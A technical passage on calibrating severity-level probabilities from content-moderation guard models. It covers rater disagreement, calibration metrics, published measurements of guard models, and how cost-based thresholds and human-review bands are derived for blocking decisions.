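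A more serious objection is that the model can treat a disagreement about principles as a difference in strictness and correct for it. One of the psychiatrists in the previous section gave high marks only to responses that said they came from an AI. A Rasch model would treat this person as a strict rater and adjust the scores towards the average. The operator would get a consistent scale but might never learn that the raters disagreed about policy. Removing erratic raters carries a similar risk, because a one-dimensional model can flag someone as erratic for being strict about one kind of content and lenient about another.

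Adjusting for rater leniency only moves scores to a common reference point, usually the average rater, and that average depends on who took part. Kennedy and colleagues call leniency a "bias" and the adjusted score "debiased", while Sachdeva and colleagues treat leniency as part of a rater's perspective. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that a classifier can take leniency as an input and predict how a rater with that leniency would answer. An operator could use such a classifier to choose a standard openly, such as that of the strictest quarter of raters, instead of accepting the average by default.

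### Pairwise comparison

Researchers can avoid the problem of leniency by showing raters two items and asking which is more harmful. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* treats such methods, including the Elo ratings used in chess, as a separate family from Rasch and similar models. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater picks A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

If item A is one logit more harmful than item B, raters comparing the two will pick A as more harmful about 73% of the time. A rater's leniency would affect both items equally, so it cancels out. Raters also don't need to share an understanding of words like "medium".

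Pairwise comparison takes more work because 1,000 items form 499,500 possible pairs, although raters need to compare only a well-chosen fraction of them. It also doesn't help when raters have different ideas of harm, because they will order some pairs differently. Comparisons alone can't show where to put a cutoff, since raters may all agree that A is worse than B when the policy should allow both or block both. Someone still has to look at items along the finished scale and decide where blocking should begin.

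## Whether a classifier's probabilities can be trusted

Suppose a filter blocks every message with a tail probability of at least 0.3. If the probabilities are accurate, about 70% of the messages right at that threshold fall below the level cutoff, and an operator may accept blocking them to catch the other 30%. But if only 10% of the messages there reach the cutoff, the filter makes nine wrong blocks for every correct one, instead of the roughly 2.3 the operator accepted.

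### How a classifier produces a probability for every level

Many classifiers compute a score z for each level and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_0) + exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + exp(z_3))

If safe, low, medium and high have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 1, their probabilities are 0.53, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.20. The tail probability at medium is the sum of the last two, 0.27.

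A guard model that outputs the name of a level can produce probabilities in the same way. The softmax runs over the model's scores for the words "safe", "low", "medium" and "high" and ignores all other words. Leaving out the other words can make weak evidence look strong. If the model gives 6% to "high", 2% to "medium" and 92% to words that aren't levels, the softmax gives 75% to "high" and 25% to "medium".

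Neither softmax nor log loss uses the order of the levels. Log loss is the −ln(p) training penalty from earlier, where p is now the probability of the true level. It treats a mix-up between neighbouring levels the same as one between opposite ends of the scale, as Cardoso, Cruz and Albuquerque (2023) point out in *Unimodal Distributions for Ordinal Regression*.

Cumulative models do use the order. The best known is the proportional-odds model, which gives each message x a single score s and calculates every tail probability from it:

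P(Y ≥ k | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − b_k)))

The boundaries b_1, b_2 and b_3 are the same for all messages. Each is a Thurstone threshold, the point where the tail probability is 0.5. Raising s by 1 multiplies the odds of reaching each level by about 2.7.

The proportional-odds model needs little training data, but it requires the log-odds to drop by the same amount from low to medium for every message. No choice of boundaries can therefore fit both the insult and the remark about Friday from earlier. The insult had tail probabilities of 0.98 at low and 0.03 at medium, a drop of 7.4 in log-odds. The remark had 0.15 and 0.14, a drop of 0.08.

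It also ranks messages in the same order at every level cutoff, because each message has only one score. If the filter can block a set of messages with the cutoff at high, it can block the same set with the cutoff at low and a different probability threshold. The two settings therefore act as one, so the operator can't block the remark while allowing the insult.

A more flexible design uses a separate yes-or-no prediction for each cutoff. Messages can then rank differently at different cutoffs, but the predictions may contradict each other. For example, a message might get a probability of 0.2 of being medium or above and 0.3 of being high or above. These can't both be right, because any message that is high or above is also medium or above. The software has to correct such cases.

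### One peak or two

On an ordered scale, if low and high are both plausible, medium usually is too. Researchers therefore often want the probabilities to have a single peak, falling on either side of the most likely level. In *Unimodality-Promoting Regularized Learning for Ordinal Regression*, Yamasaki (2026) explains that favouring this shape makes predictions less erratic when training data are scarce, but biases them where the true distribution has two peaks.

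Yamasaki estimated how common single peaks are in 21 real datasets. In the 12 datasets with four to six levels, between 82% and 100% of items had single-peaked probabilities, compared with a third of randomly generated distributions over four levels. However, the dataset estimates come from a fitted model, and 16 of the 21 datasets were made by dividing a continuous quantity into bins. Harm levels are different because people assign them by judgement and can disagree.

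Taking the order of the levels into account may matter more than producing probabilities with a single peak. Cardoso and colleagues compared 11 methods on eight datasets. A network trained with log loss alone was off by 1.05 levels on average, while their own network, which always produces a single peak, was off by 0.73. The lowest average error, 0.68, came from a method that predicts whether an item reaches each level, though its outputs had a single peak only 59% of the time.

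The probabilities for ambiguous content should often have two peaks. The remark about Friday had a probability of 0.85 for safe and 0.12 for high, with almost nothing in between. If a classifier must produce a single peak at safe, the other three probabilities can't rise from one level to the next, so high can get at most a third of the remaining 0.15, or 0.05. A filter with a cutoff at high and a threshold of 0.1 would then allow the remark instead of blocking it.

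Disagreement among experts can also produce two peaks. In *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score*, Haas, Killmaier and colleagues (2026) imagine physicians who expect patients with advanced melanoma to survive either less than a year or well over five. For harm ratings, mildly encouraging a single peak during training therefore seems safer than forcing one.

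### Calibration at a cutoff

A classifier is calibrated at level k if, among items it gives a tail probability of q at that level, a share q really are at level k or above. Of 1,000 messages with a tail probability of 0.2 at high, about 200 should be high or above. When this holds at every level, Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) call it threshold calibration in *Hierarchies of Calibration*.

Researchers more often check only the most probable label. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, calls this the most common form of calibration and warns that in safety-critical uses, the right action may depend on less likely outcomes with severe consequences. An example from Resin and colleagues, with names added for its three levels, shows what can go wrong. Suppose a classifier gives the same probabilities to every message:

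| | Safe | Medium | High | Medium or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probability | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Actual share of messages | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The most probable label is "safe", with a probability of 0.40, and it is right 40% of the time. The tail probability at medium is also correct, but the tail probability at high is three times the true share. A filter with a cutoff at high and a threshold of 0.2 would block every message, and 90% of those blocks would be wrong.

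The same check can mislead even with only two labels. Suppose a guard model labels 1,000 messages "unsafe" and 1,000 "safe", all with 90% confidence. If 800 of the "unsafe" verdicts and all of the "safe" ones are correct, the model is right 90% of the time, so it looks perfectly calibrated. But only 80% of the messages it assigned a 0.9 probability of being unsafe are unsafe, and none of those it assigned 0.1 are.

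It is better to plot one curve for each cutoff (three for a four-level scale), with the tail probability on one axis and the observed share on the other. *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* (2021) includes code for these plots. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025) also recommends them, because even the simplest models tend to reproduce the overall share of each level. In one of its examples, a bar chart of the levels revealed no problem, but the curves showed that the probabilities were too cautious.

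A classifier can be calibrated at every cutoff and still make errors that cancel out. In another example from Resin and colleagues, 25% of the items given a 0.25 probability of being at the top level belong there. But for three quarters of these items, the classifier gives the lowest level the highest probability, and only 10% of them belong at the top. For the rest, it gives the middle level the highest probability, and 70% belong at the top. A stricter standard would require that, among items given the same probabilities for all levels, the share at each level match its probability. Resin and colleagues consider this very hard to check with more than two levels. Operators can at least plot the curves separately for each language and type of harm.

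### Summarizing calibration in one number

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts items into bins by their stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and what actually happened:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |observed share in bin b − average probability in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of items in bin b and N is the total. Most studies use the confidence in the chosen label and the share of correct labels. For a cutoff, the operator should use the tail probability and the share of items at the cutoff or above, as in this invented example:

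| Messages | Average tail probability | Share at or above the cutoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 150 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.048, or 4.8%. It is low only because most messages are easy. With a threshold of 0.3, the filter would block the last two groups, where the probabilities are 20 points too high.

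ECE is also sensitive to chance. If a bin holds 20 messages with a true probability of 0.5, the observed share will differ from 0.5 by about 9 points on average, even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. Wider bins reduce this noise but can hide errors that cancel out within a bin. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) proposes sorting the items by probability instead of binning them, adding up the differences between outcomes and probabilities, and measuring how far the running total strays.

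A classifier can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without being useful. If 2% of traffic is harmful, a classifier that gives every message a probability of 0.02 has an ECE of zero but can't tell any two messages apart.

The ranked probability score measures calibration and the ability to tell messages apart together. For each level above safe, it takes the squared difference between the tail probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the item reached that level and 0 if it didn't:

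RPS = Σ (P(Y ≥ k | x) − outcome_k)²

Lower is better. Suppose a message's true grade is high, and two classifiers each give that grade a probability of 0.4. The first puts the remaining 0.6 on medium, and the second puts it on safe.

| | Tail at low | Tail at medium | Tail at high | Log loss | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on medium, 0.4 on high | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0 + 0 + 0.36 = 0.36 |
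| 0.6 on safe, 0.4 on high | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 1.08 |

Log loss depends only on the 0.4 assigned to the true level, so it is the same for both forecasts. The ranked probability score penalizes the second forecast three times as much. Haas and colleagues divide the score by the number of levels minus one, which gives 0.12 and 0.36.

They also note that the score is strictly proper, so a classifier gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. If 60% of similar messages are low and 40% are high, a forecast with those probabilities has an expected score of 0.48, which is better than the 1.00 expected for a forecast that is certain of medium.

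The score gives every cutoff equal weight, which may not suit an operator who uses only one. With a cutoff at high, the two forecasts in the table lead to the same decision at any threshold. With a cutoff at medium and a threshold of 0.5, the operator would block the message under the first forecast but allow it under the second. The score is a sum with one term per cutoff, so the operator can look at just the term for the cutoff in use.

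### Measurements of guard models

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) carried out the first large study of this question in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They tested nine guard models on 12 datasets, treating every label as either safe or unsafe. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. The worst averages were above 28%. Results also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another.

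The main problem was overconfidence. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions on one test set with at least 90% confidence, even though they were often wrong.

Overconfidence doesn't explain every result. On prompts designed to get around safety measures, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. With an F1 score that high, at most about 13% of its verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. If both figures cover the same prompts, WildGuard must have been underconfident about many of them.

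More recent guard models aren't clearly better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* introduced LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the text. The paper measured the calibration of 13 guard models on seven test sets, including these six:

| Guard model | Average ECE | Lowest and highest ECE | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8% | 1.9% to 16.0% | 0.33 |
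| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5% | 2.5% to 26.6% | 0.47 |
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 2.1% to 23.8% | 0.48 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 11.9% | 2.5% to 21.1% | 0.40 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.7% | 3.4% to 27.1% | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 3.2% to 26.9% | 0.48 |

Llama Guard 4 did worse than Llama Guard 3 on both measures. Its log loss is especially high, which suggests that it assigned extremely high probabilities to some wrong answers. Qwen3Guard was the best of the 13 at ranking unsafe items above safe ones, but it had the highest ECE in this table. The researchers ran it in strict mode, which may have raised its ECE on test sets with a looser definition of harm. LLaDA-Guard's lead over Llama Guard 3 is less than one point, much smaller than the lead over Qwen3Guard that the paper emphasizes.

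A guard model's probability can also depend on the prompt when the model is supposed to rate only the response. The same researchers attached identical safe responses to safe and unsafe prompts and had guard models rate the responses. Qwen3Guard's average probability of "unsafe" was 39 percentage points higher with unsafe prompts than with safe ones. Liu and colleagues found the same problem when they replaced the response with a single space. Llama Guard 3's average probability of "safe" was 63% after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones. A filter with this flaw may block a polite refusal because the user's request was dangerous.

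Guard models that reason before answering can have a different problem. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares one with a guard model that outputs only a label. The label-only model had an ECE of 4.3%. The reasoning model gave 99.8% of items a probability of practically 0 or 1, which leaves an operator almost no room to adjust the threshold. With the false positive rate limited to 1%, the reasoning model kept about a tenth of its recall.

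All of these studies tested a single safe/unsafe decision, so they don't show whether tail probabilities are accurate at medium or high severity. The probability of "unsafe" can't be used in place of these because it tracked severity only weakly in BingoGuard's tests.

### Asking a model how confident it is

Some commercial models don't provide token probabilities, so operators may have to prompt the model for a confidence rating instead. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) compared confidence based on token probabilities with confidence ratings, using about 1,400 items from seven test sets, half harmful and half benign. Six general-purpose open models, mostly from 2024, were prompted to flag or pass each item and give a confidence rating from 1 to 10.

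| Model | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 12.6% | 8.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 12.7% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 16.8% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 19.5% | 8.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 19.7% | 16.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 36.8% | 18.9% |

Stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities for all six models, but token probabilities better separated right answers from wrong ones. Token probabilities are therefore more useful for choosing which items to send to human reviewers, and poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking.

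A classifier can have a low ECE and still miss many harmful items. OLMo-2-7B had the best-calibrated stated confidence but missed more than half of them. Its token probabilities were also poor at identifying its mistakes. If people reviewed the half of the items on which it was least confident, it would still be wrong on 25% of the rest, compared with 8% for Gemma-2-9B.

Hu also calculated ECE separately for harmful and benign items. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 3% on harmful items and 73% on benign ones, mostly because the model flagged nearly everything. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can have a large gap. Suppose it gives 100 messages a 0.7 probability of harm, and 70 of them are harmful. If it flags them all, it is right about every harmful message and wrong about every benign one, so its 70% confidence is 30 points too low for the harmful messages and 70 points too high for the benign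 ones.

Four dedicated guard models in the same study had an average ECE of about 13%, compared with 20.5% for the general-purpose models, on test sets that didn't overlap with the guard models' known training data. The guard models also flagged fewer benign items. But Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

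### Repairing the probabilities

The most common repair is temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by a number T before the softmax. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. For a safe/unsafe model, a T of 3 turns 0.98 into 0.79 and 0.02 into 0.21. Researchers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples.

Hu found that temperature scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, with the best temperatures ranging from 2.7 to 9.0. In the comparison with the reasoning model, the label-only guard's ECE fell from 4.3% to 1.5%. Temperature scaling worked much less well for Liu and colleagues, lowering Llama Guard's average ECE on responses from 22.7% to 19.4% but raising MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%. The results probably differ because Hu fitted the temperature on half of the test items and measured ECE on the other half, while Liu and colleagues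 fitted it on one small dataset and applied it to all the others. Operators should therefore fit the temperature on their own traffic. If they use a sample with extra harmful content, they also need to correct for the base rate.

Hu writes that temperature scaling doesn't change a model's decisions. This is true for a safe/unsafe model with a threshold of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.9, the message whose probability fell from 0.98 to 0.79 would no longer be blocked, so the operator has to reconsider the threshold after scaling.

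Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled examples. They had each guard model rate a single space character, treated the resulting probabilities as the model's built-in bias, and divided its later probabilities by them. This lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of the six models, but by less than one point for three of them. WildGuard's average ECE rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. It had rated the space 99.5% safe, so the correction multiplied the odds of "unsafe" by 199 for every prompt. Its ECE fell to 0.1% on a set of harmful requests and rose to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, as one would expect if it now called nearly everything unsafe. On responses, the method worsened calibration for most models.

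With more than two levels, one temperature may not suit every cutoff. A temperature of 2 would raise the remark's tail probability at high from 0.12 to 0.23, because it moves all four levels closer to 0.25. This is a mistake if the classifier was overconfident only about the boundary between safe and low. An operator with enough labelled data can instead correct each cutoff separately:

new log-odds at level k = a_k + m_k × old log-odds at level k

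Fitting this line to human labels at that cutoff gives a_k and m_k. The operator should then check that no message has a higher tail probability at a more severe level than at a less severe one.

### Which label the probability predicts

A classifier can only be calibrated to a particular kind of label. Suppose 20% of raters would place a message at or above the cutoff, and the raters judge independently. The correct tail probability then depends on how the researchers combined the ratings:

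| Label that the classifier predicts | Correct tail probability |
|---|---|
| One rater chosen at random (the share of raters) | 0.20 |
| The majority of three raters | 0.10 |
| The most severe of two ratings | 0.36 |
| The most severe of three ratings | 0.49 |
| The most severe of five ratings | 0.67 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the filter would allow this message if it had learned from majority labels and block it if it had learned from the most severe ones. Both classifiers could be perfectly calibrated. Adjudicated labels, such as those in FlexGuard's test set, have no fixed entry in this table because the probability then refers to the adjudicator's decision, which may differ from the majority's.

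In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models repeat harmful suggestions from clinicians. Clinicians rated the harm of 259 flawed medical recommendations on a scale from "none" to "death". Two clinicians rated 114 of these and agreed on 78.1%, with a quadratic kappa of 0.88. The researchers kept the more severe rating for the 25 or so on which the two disagreed.

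This is a reasonable precaution in medicine, especially if one clinician noticed a danger that the other overlooked. But the remaining 145 recommendations had only one rating, so the dataset mixes two kinds of label. If someone trained a classifier on it, an item could count as "severe" partly because a second person had looked at it. More raters would raise the labels further, even if the recommendations were no more dangerous.

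The share of raters is usually the better target for a filter because it doesn't depend on how many people rated each item, and it shows how much they disagreed. Researchers can train for it by treating each rating as a separate example.

Using the most severe rating as the label already favours blocking. Suppose an operator decides that under-blocking is serious enough to justify blocking any message that at least 30% of raters would place at the cutoff or above. If the classifier learned from the most severe of three ratings, the equivalent probability threshold is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. An operator who used 0.3 anyway would block messages that as few as 11% of raters would place at the cutoff or above. Lowering the level cutoff from high to medium for the same reason would block still more messages. In both cases, the operator has accounted for the seriousness of under-blocking twice,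 once in the labels and again in the settings.

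## How the costs of the two errors determine the cutoff

Once an operator has put a cost on over-blocking and a cost on under-blocking, the probability threshold follows by arithmetic.

### The two-cost threshold

Let p be a message's tail probability at the level cutoff, C_over the cost of one over-blocking error and C_under the cost of one under-blocking error. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If the filter blocks the message, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_over. If it allows the message, it is wrong with probability p, and the expected cost is p × C_under. Blocking costs no more than allowing when

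(1 − p) × C_over ≤ p × C_under

Adding p × C_over to both sides gives C_over ≤ p × (C_over + C_under). Dividing by the sum of the costs gives the rule:

block when p ≥ C_over / (C_over + C_under)

If over-blocking costs 1 and under-blocking costs 4, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. A message with a tail probability of 0.3 then has an expected cost of 0.7 if the filter blocks it and 1.2 if it doesn't, so the filter should block it even though it probably belongs below the cutoff. At the threshold, the filter makes four wrong blocks for every correct one, and the four wrong blocks together cost as much as the under-blocking error that the correct one prevents.

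Machine learning papers usually credit the rule to Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which starts from the principle of choosing the prediction with the lowest expected cost. Medicine had the same rule by 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer published a version described in *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018). In that version, a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease is above 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. With B = 4 and H = 1, the threshold is again 0.2.

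The two costs affect the cutoff only through their ratio. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* that costs of 10 and 40 lead to the same decisions as costs of 1 and 4.

| C_over | C_under | Cost ratio | Probability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

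The cost ratio and the threshold are nearly equal at the bottom of the table but not at the top, so an operator shouldn't enter one in place of the other. The base rate doesn't appear in the formula because an accurate tail probability already reflects how common harmful content is.

Correct decisions can cost something too. For example, a user whose harmful message the filter rightly blocks may still file an appeal that someone has to read. Shifman Abukasis, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem*, give the formula for all four outcomes. In the notation used here, with A for the cost of a correct allow and B for the cost of a correct block, it is

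threshold = (C_over − A) / (C_over − A + C_under − B)

If each correct block costs 0.5 and the other costs stay the same, the threshold rises from 0.20 to 1 / 4.5, or 0.22.

The decision depends only on the difference between blocking and allowing the same content, so the operator has to measure both from the same baseline. Suppose an operator counts a harmless message as a gain of 1 if the filter allows it and a loss of 1 if the filter blocks it. If blocking loses only the value of that one message, this counts the loss twice and raises the threshold from 0.20 to 0.33. Elkan criticizes a widely used set of loan costs for mixing baselines in another way. The set assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same in both cases. This distorts the total cost but happens to leave the threshold at the correct value of 1/6, because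 the difference between lending and refusing is still right for each kind of customer.

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the cost. Suppose one in ten sets of instructions for an attack leads to a real attack. If "high" means that a message contains such instructions, the cost of allowing it should be a tenth of the cost of an attack. If raters reserve "high" for messages they expect to end in an attack, the tail probability already includes that one-in-ten chance, and also dividing the cost by ten would make the filter far too lenient.

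Costs can also differ between messages at the same level. *Misclassification Cost-sensitive Ensemble Learning* (Petrides and Verbeke, 2020) gives the example of card fraud, where a security check costs the same for every payment but a missed fraud costs the amount of the payment. If a check costs $5 whether or not the payment is fraudulent, the bank should check a $20 payment when the probability of fraud is at least 5/20, or 25%, and a $500 payment when it is at least 5/500, or 1%. A moderation filter could similarly use a lower threshold for a post with a large audience than for a private message.

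It is safer to ask a language model only for the probability and compare it with the threshold in ordinary code than to describe the costs in a prompt and let the model choose the action. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) found that base models fail at such decisions even when they involve only two actions and two error costs. A model may misapply the costs, or its stated probability may shift when the prompt includes them.

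### A cost for every level and action

The two-cost rule charges the same price for every message above the cutoff, whether it is a crude threat or a plan for a massacre. Operators can instead set a cost for each action at each level, as in this invented example:

| | Safe (0) | Low (1) | Medium (2) | High (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of allowing | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Cost of blocking | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
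| Allowing minus blocking | −5 | −1 | 10 | 100 |

These costs also determine the level cutoff. If the filter knew the true level, it would allow safe and low content and block the rest, because the difference in the last row turns positive at medium. When the level is uncertain, the filter multiplies each cost by the probability of that level and adds up the results:

expected cost of an action = Σ P(Y = k | x) × cost of that action at level k

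Here are three messages with different probabilities:

| Item | Safe | Low | Medium | High | Cost of allowing | Cost of blocking | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 6.15 | 3.80 | Block |
| Y | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 1.65 | 3.80 | Allow |
| Z | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.05 | 3.10 | Allow |

For X, the expected cost of allowing is 0.15 × 1 + 0.10 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 6.15, and the expected cost of blocking is 0.70 × 5 + 0.15 × 2 = 3.80. The 5% chance that X is high accounts for 5 of the 6.15.

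Simpler summaries of the probabilities give the wrong answer for at least one of these messages:

| Item | Most likely level | Mean level | Tail probability at medium | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Safe | 0.50 | 0.15 | Block |
| Y | Safe | 0.45 | 0.15 | Allow |
| Z | Low | 0.65 | 0.05 | Allow |

A filter that used the most likely level would treat Z as the worst of the three. Any cutoff on the mean level that blocked X would also block Z. X and Y have the same tail probability at medium, so no threshold on it can separate them. The tail probability at high separates these three, but it fails for other messages. For example, a message with an 80% chance of being medium and a 20% chance of being safe has no chance of being high, yet allowing it would cost 8 and blocking it only 1.

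The correct rule uses all the tail probabilities at once. With T1, T2 and T3 for the tail probabilities at low, medium and high, the filter should block when

4 × T1 + 11 × T2 + 90 × T3 ≥ 5

The threshold of 5 is the amount the filter would save by allowing, rather than blocking, a message that is certainly safe. Each weight is the increase in "allowing minus blocking" from one level to the next: from −5 to −1, from −1 to 10, and from 10 to 100. X scores 7.35, Y 2.85 and Z 2.95, so only X reaches the threshold.

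The mean level is the sum of the tail probabilities, T1 + T2 + T3, so it gives every step up the scale the same weight. A cutoff on the mean is therefore right only if every step adds the same cost, and there is no reason to expect that on an ordinal scale. The two-cost rule instead puts all the weight on a single tail probability.

The same costs show how quickly the required probability should fall as severity rises, which an operator needs to know to combine scores like Google's. Suppose a message is either safe or at one particular severity level. If that level is medium, the filter should block the message when the probability that it is harmful is at least 5 / (5 + 10), or 0.33. If the level is high, the threshold falls to 5 / (5 + 100), or about 0.05. If the level is low, the filter should never block the message, because allowing it has the lower cost even when the filter is certain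 it is at that level.

Operators can add other actions in the same way. Suppose a filter can also show a warning before the message, with costs of 1, 1, 4 and 60 at the four levels. The warning's expected cost is 4.25 for X, 1.45 for Y and 1.15 for Z. It now has the lowest expected cost for Y, but blocking is still best for X and allowing is still best for Z. Elkan notes that an action is pointless if some other action costs no more at any level. An example would be a warning that annoyed people as much as a block and prevented no harm.

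### When one cutoff on a score is enough

Many products give the operator only one score per message and let them choose a cutoff on it. No other rule based on that score can do better if two things are true:

- The cost of allowing minus the cost of blocking rises, or at least never falls, from each level to the next.
- A higher score never comes with a lower tail probability at any level.

If the cost difference never falls as harm increases, none of the weights in the weighted sum is negative. If, in addition, no tail probability falls as the score rises, the sum can't fall either. The lower-cost choice can therefore switch to blocking at most once as the score rises, and the score where it switches is the cutoff.

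Karlin and Rubin (1956), in *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*, proved a more general result under a stricter assumption about the score. For any two levels, the higher the score, the more it has to favour the higher level over the lower one. With this assumption, the cost difference doesn't have to rise at every step, as long as it changes from negative to positive only once. Their result also covers more than two actions. If warning were a third action, the filter would need two cutoffs, allowing the lowest scores, warning about those in the middle and blocking the highest.

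The costs in the example rise as they should, from −5 to 100, but X and Z violate the condition on the score:

| Item | T1 (low or above) | T2 (medium or above) | T3 (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Z | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0 |

X can't have the higher score because its tail probability at low is only half of Z's, and Z can't because its tail probabilities at medium and high are lower than X's. So neither message is more harmful than the other in a sense every operator would have to accept. Suppose another operator assigns a cost of 0 to allowing safe content, 1 to low, 2 to medium and 3 to high, and a cost of 0.6 to any block. The expected cost of allowing is then 0.50 for X and 0.65 for Z, so this operator should block Z and allow X. That is the reverse of the first operator's decisions, so a single score can work for only one of them.

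The weighted sum 4 × T1 + 11 × T2 + 90 × T3 is a single score with a cutoff at 5, but it suits only one set of costs. A company that runs filters for many customers should therefore give them the probability of every level and let them apply their own weights.

The proportional-odds model always meets the condition on the score because all its tail probabilities rise together. This is useful only if the model is right, since it can't produce the probabilities of X and Z. An ordinary guard model's probability of "unsafe" may not meet the condition, since it was only weakly related to severity in BingoGuard's tests.

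The condition on costs can fail as well. On a self-harm scale, the top level might include messages from people who are about to hurt themselves. If blocking such a message gives the person an error instead of help, blocking may do more harm at the top level than at the one below. If the only choices are to block or allow, the best rule might then be to block the middle of the scale and allow both ends. A third action, such as showing a crisis line, would usually be better.

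### Sending uncertain content to human reviewers

Operators can also have people decide the doubtful cases. Statisticians call this a reject option because the classifier leaves those cases undecided. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the formal analysis to Chow, who worked out the best rule in 1957 and returned to the problem in 1970.

Suppose a review costs r and the reviewer is always right. Review is then worthwhile when it costs less than both automatic actions. It beats allowing when r < p × C_under, and it beats blocking when r < (1 − p) × C_over. Solving both for p gives the review band:

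review when r / C_under < p < 1 − r / C_over

With costs of 1 and 4 and r = 0.2, the band runs from 0.2/4 = 0.05 to 1 − 0.2/1 = 0.80.

| Tail probability | Cost of allowing | Cost of blocking | Cost of review | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.20 | Allow |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.20 | Review |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Review |
| 0.90 | 3.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Block |

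The band narrows as the review cost r rises. It runs from 0.125 to 0.50 at r = 0.5 and shrinks to the single point 0.2, the threshold without review, at r = 0.8. At that point, allowing and blocking both cost 0.8, so a review that costs more is never the best choice. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives the general condition that r must be below C_over × C_under / (C_over + C_under).

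*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that when both errors cost 1, the band runs from r to 1 − r and is centred on 0.5. When the costs differ, the band should not be centred on 0.5. With costs of 1 and 4, a band from 0.3 to 0.7 would leave out messages scored 0.2, where an automatic decision has the highest expected cost.

With a cost for every level, the filter should compare the cost of review with that of the cheapest automatic action. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) shows that this comparison is optimal for any table of costs, provided the cost of review is the same for every item. The comparison must also count the cost of the decision made after review. Suppose a review costs 1. Z has a 55% chance of being low, and allowing low content costs 1 even when it is the right decision, so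 reviewing Z costs 1 + 0.55 = 1.55 in total. The filter should allow Z automatically, which costs only 1.05. Reviewing X or Y costs 1.15 in total, which is less than the 3.80 and 1.65 of their cheapest automatic actions, so both should go to a reviewer.

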